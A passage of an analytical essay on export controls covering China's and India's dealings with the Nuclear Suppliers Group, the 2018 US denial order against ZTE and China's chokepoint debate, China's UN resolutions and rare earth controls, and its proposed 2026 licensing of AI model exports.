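China moved towards the group's rules over about eight years, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Fact Sheet* (2004) gives the main steps. In May 1996 China promised not to help nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards. In October 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee, a related group that interprets the NPT's rule on exports. It applied to the NSG in January 2004, by which time its own control lists covered everything on the group's lists. The members admitted it that year, while the missile regime turned it down.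 The NSG admits members by consensus, so Washington must have agreed to China's entry.

China's 1997 regulations forbade assistance to any facility without safeguards, but they did not require a buyer to accept safeguards at all its other facilities. The group's Warsaw rule did, so as a member China would have to stop selling reactors to Pakistan, its close partner, unless an exception applied.

In September 2010 Pakistan told the IAEA's annual conference that the China National Nuclear Corporation would build two more reactors at Chashma, in Punjab. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Jiang Yu said the cooperation was peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and consistent with both countries' international obligations. Her answer was fair under the NPT, which requires safeguards only on the exported goods, but it did not address the stricter NSG rule.

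China has argued that its contracts were old enough to be exempt, but sources disagree about their age. Hibbs reports a Chinese claim that the supply agreements for all of China's reactor exports to Pakistan predate 1992. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *China Nuclear Chronology* (2011) dates the original contract for the two reactors to 2003. Both could be correct if a general agreement came first and a contract for these reactors followed. An agreement from before April 1992 would fall within the exception as written, but if the exemption rested on a 2003 contract, China would have to argue that "existing" meant existing when it joined the group.

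Many members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group objected to China's reactor sales to Pakistan but could not stop them, because the group does not decide jointly on licences. China was still exporting reactors to Pakistan in 2024.

### Washington's exemption for India

While China was stretching an existing exception for Pakistan, the United States was seeking a new one for India. The Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner and a counterweight to China, and in July 2005 the two governments announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation. The Warsaw rule, which Washington had pressed for in 1992, was an obstacle to those plans.

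The suppliers failed to agree in August 2008. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland wanted more conditions. On 6 September, after three days of intense American lobbying, the group approved the exemption. India had separated its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones, accepted safeguards on the civilian ones and promised to continue its moratorium on testing. In return, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *India NSG Exemption* (2008) allowed members to sell it trigger-list and dual-use goods for peaceful use in civilian facilities under safeguards. Its military plants stayed closed to inspectors, the arrangement the Warsaw rule had been meant to prevent.

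China could have stopped the exemption by withholding its consent but did not. It may have disliked the decision but not wanted to be the only government blocking it.

The American approach was more orderly than the Chinese one. Washington asked the group to change the rule and obtained commitments from India, and members have to report the transfers they approve. China sold reactors to Pakistan under an interpretation of the rule that many members rejected. But India and Pakistan ended up in much the same position, importing reactors under safeguards while keeping weapons programmes closed to inspectors.

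### India's application and the Seoul meeting

India formally applied for membership by letter on 10 May 2016, according to The Wire. Pakistan applied nine days later. The members discussed the question at their annual meeting in Seoul that June.

NSG members agreed in 2001 on five factors to consider when a government applies. The government should be able to supply the listed goods, follow the guidelines, have export controls in law and support non-proliferation efforts. It should also belong to the NPT, one of five treaties on nuclear-free zones or an equivalent agreement, and comply with it fully. India did not meet the last factor on any ordinary reading. But the text lists these as factors "among others" that members "should" consider, and France took part from 1975 although it did not join the NPT until 1992. Indian commentators, including one in South Asian Voices, therefore argue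 that NPT membership is not mandatory.

A Chinese spokeswoman called the Non-Proliferation Treaty the "bedrock" of the non-proliferation system (World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership*). She said China's position applied to every country outside the treaty and did not target any one of them. A year later, spokesman Geng Shuang said nothing had changed (Newslaundry's *China says no to India's NSG membership, again* (2017)). China also said India had to sign the treaty and that its admission would take "patient negotiations" (PTI's *India must sign Non-Proliferation Treaty to gain entry into Nuclear Suppliers Group*).

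How isolated China was in Seoul, where the members met behind closed doors, is less clear. Newsweek Pakistan reported that India's spokesman blamed "procedural hurdles persistently raised by one country". The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, gave two different counts on consecutive days. *Six nations oppose India's NSG membership* (2016) was followed by *India fails to get NSG membership* (2016), which reported that 47 of the 48 members supported India. Before the meeting, diplomats quoted in Reuters' *China leads resistance to India joining nuclear export club* had also named New Zealand, Ireland, Turkey, South Africa and Austria as opponents. South Africa and Turkey came to support India within about two months. Some of the others may have been content to let China take the blame. Hibbs found that by 2024 a significant number of supplier states, including some that officially supported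 India, did not favour admitting India or Pakistan.

Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former chairman of the group, tried to resolve the impasse by proposing criteria that could apply to all future candidates. One government objected on procedural grounds, and others thought the criteria would let in India but not Pakistan.

### Principle, Pakistan or rivalry

China's public argument has some support beyond its own statements. China kept the same position for years, and the NSG's 2001 membership factors mention the NPT. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which have no nuclear weapons and no border dispute with India, also had doubts about admitting India. According to Dawn, most of the hold-outs opposed admitting a state outside the NPT and wanted any admission to follow criteria that applied equally to all.

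China's private conduct fits the argument less well. Participants told Hibbs that China encouraged Pakistan to apply in step with India and would not approve India's application without in effect opening the way for Pakistan's. If new members had to belong to the NPT, Pakistan could not qualify either, and criteria covering both countries would be unnecessary. A Chinese diplomat could reply that equal treatment was a fallback in case other members insisted on dropping the NPT condition. That is consistent, but it would mean that China did not treat NPT membership as an absolute requirement.

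Concern for Pakistan better explains China's position. If India joined first, it could veto Pakistan's membership forever. Yet in 2024 participants reported no pressure from China, on Pakistan's behalf or otherwise, to decide the two applications. Beijing may be satisfied with the deadlock, since its reactor exports continue and India has no vote on the rules that govern them.

The evidence for rivalry with India is plentiful but circumstantial. Indian and Chinese troops have clashed on their Himalayan frontier, and the United States backed India partly as a counterweight to China. India is also developing missiles that can reach targets throughout China, according to a SIPRI assessment in Business Today's *India expands nuclear edge over Pakistan; China races ahead in warhead buildup* (2026). None of this shows what Chinese officials thought about the suppliers' group.

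The improvement in relations between China and India since October 2024 offers a rough test of these explanations. Direct flights resumed a year later. In early 2026, by India's account, a Chinese vice foreign minister said that China understood and respected India's wish for a permanent seat on the Security Council (MGR Online's *มหาอำนาจชาติที่6!จีนไม่ขวางอินเดีย ปรารถนาก้าวเป็นสมาชิกถาวรUNSC* (2026)). Beijing has announced no similar softening on the NSG, so its position there does not simply follow the state of relations with Delhi. This favours the other two explanations, but only slightly, because a lasting wish to deny India equal status would persist even as relations improved.

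### India joins the clubs that China is outside

With American support, India did join three other supplier regimes between 2016 and 2018, none of which requires members to comply with the NPT.

| Regime | India | China |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Applied in 2016, still outside | Member since 2004 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Member since 2016 | Applied in 2004, still outside |
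| Wassenaar Arrangement | Member since 2017 | Outside |
| Australia Group | Member since 2018 | Outside |

The missile regime also decides by consensus, so India can now block China's entry there, as China blocks India's in the NSG. An official from one NSG government told Hibbs that "India has been difficult" inside the other regimes, but gave no details. Soon after joining the missile regime, India agreed to produce an advanced long-range cruise missile with Russia, which annoyed Western members that had supported its entry.

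To a Chinese critic, the treatment of India and China is good evidence that export control regimes reward friends of the United States. India joined three of them without signing the NPT, while the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) turned down China, an NPT member since 1992. China's admission to the NSG, within a year of applying and with American consent, is the obvious counterexample. China's poor record on missile exports also gave MTCR members a reason to hesitate that was unrelated to alliances.

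### The former critic as gatekeeper

Beijing once called the NPT discriminatory, but at the NSG's 2016 plenary in Seoul it used the treaty's terms to keep out India, which had tested its first nuclear device ten years after China. India had also called the treaty discriminatory for decades. It regarded the NSG as an unjust cartel until the 2000s, when it grew closer to Washington and began to see itself as one of the nuclear haves. Both governments became more attached to the rules as their own position under them improved, so the change is not peculiar to China.

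China replies that it was defending the treaty against an American exception. This is a strong criticism of Washington, which had promoted the Warsaw rule, won an exemption from it for a strategic partner and then lobbied for that partner's membership. Several governments with no interest in helping Pakistan also disliked what Dawn called a "tailor-made" solution for an American ally. But the argument is a weak defence of China's own record. China had consented to the exemption in 2008, and at Chashma it gave Pakistan much the same benefit, relying on a disputed contract date. A government mainly concerned with the treaty would have had good reason to refuse both.

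China's veto has denied India influence and prestige more than technology. The 2008 exemption lets India import reactors and fuel, and India's friends in the group would block the consensus needed to withdraw it. At least ten supplier states have signed nuclear cooperation agreements with India. Its planned American and French power plants have stalled, but officials in the countries involved told Hibbs that the biggest obstacle was India's law on liability for accidents. India has no say, however, when the members revise the guidelines and control lists. China has had the same complaint about the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Missile Technology Control Regime.

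### The position in 2026

In July 2025 the Indian government told parliament that its application to join the NSG was still under consideration. *India's Application for Membership to the NSG* (Department of Atomic Energy, 2025) says the government understood that no member explicitly opposed India, but that some had raised procedural objections "ostensibly" because India was outside the NPT. The government had no plan to sign the treaty to join the group.

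India passed a law later that year to make it easier for foreign nuclear companies to enter its market. The law may help India's power industry more than membership would, but EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* doubted that it would help India join the group. India is still collecting endorsements. In June 2026 Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership, according to Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* (2026).

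The group's public statements from 2016 to at least 2019 mentioned discussions on states outside the NPT. The *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025) did not mention them, and neither did the Argentine ambassador Francisco Tropepi when he reported on the group's work to the NPT review conference in May 2026 (*Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, 2026). Jordan and Namibia have also applied, but the group still has 48 members.

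## The ZTE order and the debate on chokepoint technologies, 2018–2022

The Nuclear Suppliers Group can change a rule only if its 48 member governments agree, but a single official in the US Commerce Department signed the April 2018 order against ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecoms network equipment. Less than four weeks later, the company had stopped its main operations. Commerce had a strong legal case, since ZTE had admitted to illegal sales and then to lying about how it had punished the people responsible. In China, the order started a long argument about why such a large company could not survive without American parts.

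### The sales, the settlement and the letters

Reuters reported in 2012 that ZTE had contracts to supply American hardware and software to Iran's largest telecoms carrier, and the Commerce Department began to investigate. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China's ZTE to plead guilty, settle with U.S*, ZTE shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences between January 2010 and January 2016. ZTE's Iranian business as a whole was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the order against the company (Federal Register, 2018). ZTE also sent telecoms equipment to North Korea.

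ZTE knew it was breaking American law. In 2011 its legal department wrote a memorandum on how to evade the export rules, and the chief executive approved it. ZTE later told investigators that its shipments to Iran had stopped in March 2012. Early in 2016 it set up a "Contract Data Induction Team" to destroy records of shipments after that date, and made each member sign a secrecy agreement that carried a penalty of one million yuan, about $150,000, for breaking it. That March the Commerce Department cut off ZTE's American supplies for the first time, which led the company to negotiate, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S.* ZTE began correcting its false statements in April.

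In March 2017 ZTE agreed to plead guilty and accepted a combined penalty of $1.19 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*. It paid $892 million. Commerce suspended the remaining $300 million and a seven-year denial order, which bars a named company from receiving goods subject to US export rules. Either could take effect if ZTE broke the terms of the settlement, which included answering official questions truthfully.

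In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE told the US government that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees involved in the violations. When the Commerce Department asked for details in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and that all but one of the employees had received their 2016 bonuses. Commerce later said that ZTE had rewarded illegal activity with bonuses. The order describes less blatant conduct, in which ZTE promised to cut some annual bonuses by 30 to 50 per cent but paid them in full.

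ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to spare some employees a reprimand. Richard Majauskas, the official deciding the case, answered that the company had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. He also doubted that a further $300 million penalty would reform the company when $892 million in penalties had not. On 15 April 2018 he activated the denial order, which was to run until March 2025.

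### Why one order could stop a company

The denial order restricted ZTE as a buyer, unlike a control list, which restricts goods based on what they can do. ZTE could not receive anything subject to US export rules, however ordinary, including parts, software and technical knowledge.

The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the order also covered re-exports and applied to "any person", so a European distributor with American chips in its warehouse faced the same ban on supplying ZTE as the American manufacturer. Nobody could use an American part to repair equipment that ZTE already owned, wherever the equipment came from. CoCom had relied on allied governments to enforce its lists, but the 2018 order left them nothing to decide because it applied to American parts in any country.

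ZTE depended on American products, including semiconductors from Qualcomm and optical components from Lumentum, according to BNN Bloomberg. On 9 May, it told investors that "the major operating activities of the company have ceased" (Meyer 2018, *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations*). Customers could no longer buy its phones online, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported in *ZTE business operations 'have ceased' after US denial order*.

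Four days after the notice, President Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast" because too many people in China had lost their jobs. He did this against the advice of American law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) gives the terms of the settlement that followed in June:

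- ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow
- it replaced its whole board and senior leadership
- for ten years it would keep a compliance team that Commerce chose and that answered to Commerce
- it accepted a new denial order, suspended for ten years

The Commerce Department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money. In June, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had said, "We still retain the power to shut them down again," according to Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018).

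Washington had nearly eliminated ZTE, a Chinese competitor, by 9 May and then let it recover, which counts against a simple version of the entrenchment claim. But the president also overrode his own officials during a trade dispute, for reasons unrelated to ZTE's conduct. Beijing could reasonably conclude that Washington would bargain over a legal penalty, as it had over missile sanctions in the 1990s. ZTE also now had American-appointed monitors inside the company, a much closer form of supervision than the meters on the machine tools of 1994.

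### Thirty-five technologies

Three days after the ban, *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, began a series on technologies that China could not make well enough. The first article was about high-end chips, according to The China Project's *China should stop exaggerating its technological advancements, says state-owned newspaper editor* (2018). By July the paper had covered 35 technologies. It called them 卡脖子 (literally "neck-gripping", usually translated as "chokepoint"). China had to import these technologies, and a foreign government could cut them off.

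The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated an official summary of the series, which China's education ministry had put online in September 2020. In CSET's *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies* (2021), the entry on chips has the title "ZTE's Chip Problem, China's Worry". It says that China mass-produced chips at 28 nanometres while the best foreign factories had reached 10, and that it imported all its high-speed chips. Eight of the 35 technologies concerned the design and manufacture of advanced chips, by the count of Defense One (2024). The series as a whole ranged much more widely, as these six examples show:

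| Technology | China's position, according to the series | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for chips | Best Chinese machine worked to 90 nanometres, foreign ones to a dozen or so | Keeping two moving tables aligned to within 2 nanometres |
| Vacuum evaporators for phone and television displays | No Chinese maker; Canon Tokki of Japan dominated the high end and built about a dozen a year at most | Placing material with an error of no more than 5 micrometres |
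| Heavy-duty gas turbines | Essentially imported | Foreign makers licensed only the less important parts and kept the designs |
| Milling cutters for repairing railway track | Imported | Engineers knew which metals were in the alloy but not the proportions |
| High-end capacitors and resistors | Best ones came from Japan | Making every piece in a batch nearly identical |
| Airworthiness approval for aircraft engines | Rules much like the American ones | Too few Chinese engines to gain experience in testing them |

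Most of these gaps came from the leading companies' precision, trade secrets and long practice, advantages they would have had without any export controls. Controls did contribute to the gap in lithography, because American pressure later kept the best Dutch machine out of China. In April 2026, *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres 2026) found that China still lacked high-end equipment, though its companies were starting to make near-frontier chips on older machines.

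CSET judged the most acute chokepoints to be high-end electronic components and special steels, markets dominated by a few companies in the United States and other democracies. CSET also found that the articles put much of the blame on China itself. Chinese universities made discoveries that never reached the market, and manufacturers, including state-owned ones, often distrusted domestic parts and bought from foreign suppliers they knew. This buying habit would have kept domestic suppliers short of the customers they needed to improve, and a foreign ban can break it by leaving manufacturers no choice. The articles also claimed progress in replacing imports through Chinese research, reverse engineering and the purchase of foreign companies.

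Because the series is about weaknesses, it does not give a balanced measure of Chinese industry. CSET valued it for being specific, since official Chinese documents often complain that "others" control core technologies without explaining which technologies or which others. The list was useful in Washington for the same reason, and CSET's director attached all 35 items to his *Testimony before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (Murdick, 2022).

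### Liu Yadong against boasting

Liu Yadong, the editor of *Science and Technology Daily*, explained the purpose of the series at a seminar in Beijing on 21 June 2018. He said the large gap between China and the West should be common knowledge, and that the gap became a problem only when people who exaggerated China's achievements "fooled the leadership, the public and even themselves". He also complained of weak theoretical knowledge, missing skills and too little patience to finish projects. South China Morning Post's *China must stop fooling itself it is a world leader* notes that cinemas were showing *Amazing China*, a propaganda film about the country's progress under Xi, when the series began. Liu wanted the public to learn where China "is not amazing, and is enslaved to others".

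The boasting he had in mind included a Xinhua article that credited China with "four new great inventions" (high-speed rail, electronic payments, bike sharing and online shopping), none of which originated in China.

*Global Times*, usually a nationalist paper, praised the speech and added that Chinese people should stay optimistic and not allow other countries to contain China. The article thus combined self-criticism with suspicion of the West. An article in *China Daily* that August cited ZTE's crisis and rated Chinese science and technology significantly below American. *The Diplomat* (2018) called the ban a watershed in how China discussed its science.

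Liu also argued, on tactical grounds, that boasting encouraged foreigners to see China as a threat. The government was telling the media at the time to play down Made in China 2025, its plan for industrial modernisation, so his speech suited official needs. One critic quoted in Chemistry World's *Policy change looks to move away from scientific hype* suspected that the speech was meant to distract foreigners while China went on acquiring their knowledge. The speech seems ill-suited to that purpose, since it accused Chinese publicists of misleading the country's leaders. Liu was also still making his case at home a year later, in a lecture to more than 600 teachers and students, according to Wuhan University's *Liu Yadong Talked about Technological Innovation* (2019). By then others had taken the self-criticism further. In a 2019 interview about creativity in science, Gao Fu, the head of China's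 disease control centre, paired the neck-gripping problem with a "brain-gripping" one (卡脑子).

### From a newspaper series to the five-year plan

Chinese leaders had worried about imported technology before the ZTE order. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* notes that Xi often used the term "core technology" in a speech in April 2016. A national innovation strategy of the same year described others' control of such technologies as a problem. In late May 2018, six weeks after the order, Xi told China's two main scientific academies that the nation's standing in the world depended on self-reliance (Xinhua). The party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the speech nearly three years later, as the government released its five-year plan for 2021–25, which centred on science and technology (DigiChina's *Xi Jinping*).

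In September 2020, the month the education ministry put the summary online, Xi told scientists that China relied on imports for "some critical devices, components, and raw materials". The state's main science fund had started an emergency project on the chokepoint problem, according to the newsletter The Asymmetric, and Beijing had set up a national system to protect its technology companies.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to ZTE. Analysts quoted by the South China Morning Post linked the plan's drive for self-sufficiency to the sanctions on both ZTE and Huawei, China's largest telecoms company. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chokepoint Consortium* gives more weight to Huawei, whose chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, was arrested in Vancouver in December 2018. The newspaper series had ended five months before her arrest, so the public debate began with ZTE. But ZTE was back in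 business by then, and the continuing pressure on Huawei gave officials a more lasting reason to spend money.

The link from ZTE to CoCom is much weaker in these texts. In a discussion on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language website of *Global Times*, the interviewer asked researchers about American technological "blockade" and containment. One of them replied that China had to stop imitating and invest in basic research. The exchange recalls the language of the 1950s embargo but does not mention the embargo itself, so any connection to CoCom is an inference. The series' entries on chips, lithography and operating systems do not mention CoCom either. China explicitly warned about a "new COCOM" in its April 2022 submission to the United Nations, but that warning concerned the supplier regimes.

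The ZTE order would also have been a poor parallel to CoCom. CoCom restricted exports to a whole country, whereas Washington had punished one company for offences the company admitted, and ZTE could settle. The two cases are similar mainly because China depended on foreign suppliers in both.

### The chip rules of October 2022

According to *Great Power Chokepoints* (Duchâtel, 2022), by September 2022 Washington was restricting China's access to lithography machines, chip-design software and AI chips. The first two had been on the newspaper's list. One of Washington's tools was the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In June the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that Washington could "shut down" any Chinese chip company it caught selling to Russia, because almost every chip in the world depended on American equipment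 and software (The Diplomat, 2022).

The Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* reports that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September that export controls could be a "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. In the same speech he dropped the earlier aim of staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible. Because he stated this aim openly, analysts do not have to infer from the rules that the United States intends to preserve its lead in chips.

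The rules that the Commerce Department announced on 7 October 2022 required a licence to send China the most advanced chips for AI and supercomputers, or the equipment to make advanced chips there. They also limited the help Americans could give to Chinese factories producing advanced chips. Commerce defined the restricted chips by their performance, so the rules covered every buyer in China, whether or not it had broken any law. ZTE had ended its ban by paying a fine and accepting monitors, but a Chinese company that wanted these chips could only apply for a licence, which Commerce would normally refuse.

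## China's own export controls and its United Nations campaign, 2020–2026

China passed its own Export Control Law in October 2020. Less than ten months before the American chip rules of October 2022, it also won a vote in the UN General Assembly against "undue restrictions" on technology exports to developing countries. It has pursued both policies since, and in October 2026 its Commerce Ministry proposed licences for exporting the country's most advanced AI models.

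### The peaceful-uses resolution

China put its draft to the Assembly's disarmament committee in the autumn of 2021. It was China's first arms control proposal at the UN in 30 years, according to *Arms-curbs proposal by China passed in UN* (Zhang, 2021). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed 26 other sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia. Huang reported for the South China Morning Post that a Chinese representative complained of the "abuse" of export controls, and that the United States was one of 55 countries that voted against the draft in the committee. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 76/234 on 24 December, by 78 votes to 53 with 32 abstentions.

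The UN General Assembly resolution, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), closely follows Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but goes beyond nuclear energy. It claims that all states have an "inalienable right" to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information for peaceful purposes, and that control arrangements should be "transparent and open to participation by all States", a standard no supplier regime meets.

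Western opponents objected that this would weaken the nonproliferation regimes, and the wording partly supports them. The text never defines "undue". One clause calls for arrangements to ensure that "no restrictions" apply to peaceful technology that developing countries need for sustainable development. An exporter who took this literally could hardly refuse a machine tool to any developing country that stated a civilian purpose. Opening the regimes to everyone would also admit the buyers they were set up to watch, and under consensus rules each of those buyers could block changes to the control lists. China can point to other clauses, which warn against misusing peaceful trade for proliferation and leave existing nonproliferation obligations intact. The resolution urges governments to act but cannot bind them.

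It also asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The resulting United Nations report includes replies from the United States, Britain, Venezuela and the European Union. China's views, dated April 2022, contained the warning about a "new COCOM".

The UN General Assembly adopted a second resolution in December 2022. The 2021 text had recognised the right to exchange technology "in accordance with relevant international obligations". In 2022 the Assembly dropped that condition from the sentence but kept the warning against abuse. It adopted the third resolution on 2 December 2024 by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions.

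Support grew by 27 votes between 2021 and 2024, while the opposition did not shrink. Abstentions fell by eight. Some of the growth came from higher attendance, as 19 more countries voted in 2024 than in 2021, when the vote took place on Christmas Eve.

### The Export Control Law and rare earths

China's Export Control Law took effect on 1 December 2020 and put controls on dual-use, military and nuclear goods under one statute. It lets Beijing respond in kind when another country "abuses" export controls to harm China's security or interests. A Chinese diplomat made the same charge of abuse at the UN a year later.

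Controls under this law look much like the American ones described earlier. In November 2026 the Commerce Ministry used it to restrict exports of some legged robots, which can do reconnaissance and bomb disposal. A legged robot needs a licence if it meets any of seven conditions, such as a top speed of at least 20 kilometres an hour or the ability to work at 55°C, HK01 (2026) reported. Exporters of robots close to the limits must declare the exact figures to customs. The ministry cited nonproliferation duties and international practice.

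The rare earth controls have had more effect abroad. Rare earths are metals used in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles, and China refines more than 90 per cent of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, during the tariff dispute with President Trump, China began requiring export licences for seven of them. On 9 October it announced controls on five more, and on the technology for mining and refining rare earths and for making magnets.

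The October measures also covered goods made outside China. From 1 December, a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to ship a product containing certain Chinese rare earths from one foreign country to another, according to The Nation Thailand's *China escalates rare earth controls to include mining technologies* (2025). Chinese officials would refuse licences for foreign armed forces and decide case by case on uses in chip research and in AI with military potential.

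Global Rift compares the Chinese measure with American controls on semiconductors. Like the Foreign Direct Product Rule, it applied to goods made abroad, such as a German motor with a magnet made of Chinese metal. The designs are so similar that Chinese officials very probably had the American rules in mind. The ministry also gave a similar reason, complaining that foreigners had passed on controlled Chinese goods for military use, much as American officials had complained when machine tools turned up at Nanchang in 1995.

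The rule on foreign-made goods never took effect. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The licensing requirements of April 2025 remain in force.

China also singled out the United States by name in December 2024, the month of its third UN resolution, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and very hard industrial materials to the country. Many observers took the ban as retaliation for new American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China has paused the ban until 27 January 2027, but Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told VOA that a separate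 prohibition on sales to US military users still applies. The ban does not strictly contradict the resolution's complaint about undue restrictions, which concerns exports to developing countries, but it is much harder to reconcile with the general demand for non-discrimination.

### Announcement 48

The AI proposals use a different instrument, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) notes that the catalogue dates from 2001 and is based on the Foreign Trade Law, outside the dual-use system. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Later additions mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and battery materials.

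In June 2026 Washington restricted foreign access to two American models. On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had met Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including those whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run it. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) discusses this report alongside Xi's speech in Shanghai ten days later, where he offered to help other countries develop AI and to promote Chinese open-source models.

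The two ministries responsible for the catalogue issued Announcement 48 on 16 October. It proposes 40 additions, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the official text from the Commerce Ministry. China would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require licences for 26. Six of the bans are in AI, by the count of the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). They cover:

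- AI that writes and disguises malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems
- models trained on China's "core data", a class of highly sensitive national data
- high-performance AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for use in defence and similar settings
- systems that check whether media are authentic and that help to police transfers of Chinese network data abroad

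The licence requirements cover more ordinary commerce, including some designs for AI and memory chips, software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 AI processors, tools for finding software flaws, and translation of China's minority languages. A developer would also need a licence to export a large model's core technology, meaning its weights, source code, architecture and training methods, if the model meets any of three tests.

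One is a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the same number used in President Biden's 2023 executive order and in California law (ChinaTalk, 2026). No released Chinese model is known to have reached it, and the largest had used about a fifth as much.

A threshold of 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, matters more for now. ChinaTalk found four Chinese models above it, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese developers are short of computing power and often build models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, with 50 billion active at once, and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training would take 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is less than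 a tenth of the compute threshold, so only the parameter threshold would cover it.

The remaining test is whether a model ranks among the world's top ten in performance, specialised skills, usage, safety, training efficiency or another measure. Read literally, this test could restrict a model for being among the ten safest. The draft does not specify whose ranking counts.

A separate entry requires a licence for models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class than core data, even if the data stay in China. A developer is exempt if the important data are lawfully public, or if they make up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training material and the developer meets several other conditions.

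### What counts as exporting a model

The Commerce Ministry's answer, as Xinhua (2026) reported it, depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The same model can therefore fall under different rules:

| How a Chinese company offers a restricted model abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use it online, through an app, a website or a connection to their own software | Outside the controls |
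| The company runs it on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| The company installs it on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |
| The company publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence, with approval more or less on filing |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

The proposed rule is milder than the July discussions suggested, because foreigners could still use even the best Chinese models online. But a company would have to apply for a licence before publishing a new model above the thresholds, which would let the ministry block the release. According to ChinaTalk, this gives developers an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

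One part of the announcement took effect at once. Since 16 October, anyone exporting a listed technology has had to register beforehand, giving the recipient, country, intended use and expected value. The rule covers sales of ownership, licences for foreign use, cases where a foreigner takes control of the technology's owner, and anything else the ministry specifies. It also covers exports that were already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent in earlier revisions and thinks the ministry wants data before it decides what to license. ChinaTalk also links the rule on foreign control to Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but Beijing made it undo the purchase.

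The comment period closed on 15 November. Five days later, Akin still considered the scope of both the controls and the registration duty unsettled. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, described the list as a proposal. So in early December companies had to register, but the new AI bans and licence requirements did not yet apply.

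### Misuse, security and leverage

Beijing defends the proposals mainly as protection against misuse. The ministry argued that terrorists or other hostile groups could attack critical systems with AI-written malicious code, and that export restrictions would help keep AI under human control. It said the revision was routine and aimed at no country, and that exporters could still freely sell the great majority of AI technologies. Two days after the comment period closed, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences made the same case in Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026). He called export controls a sovereign right that some countries use reasonably and others abuse.

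On this view the two policies are consistent, because China objects to the abuse of export controls, not to the controls themselves. The UN resolutions allow for that distinction. China also published its draft and took comments for a month, which CoCom never did.

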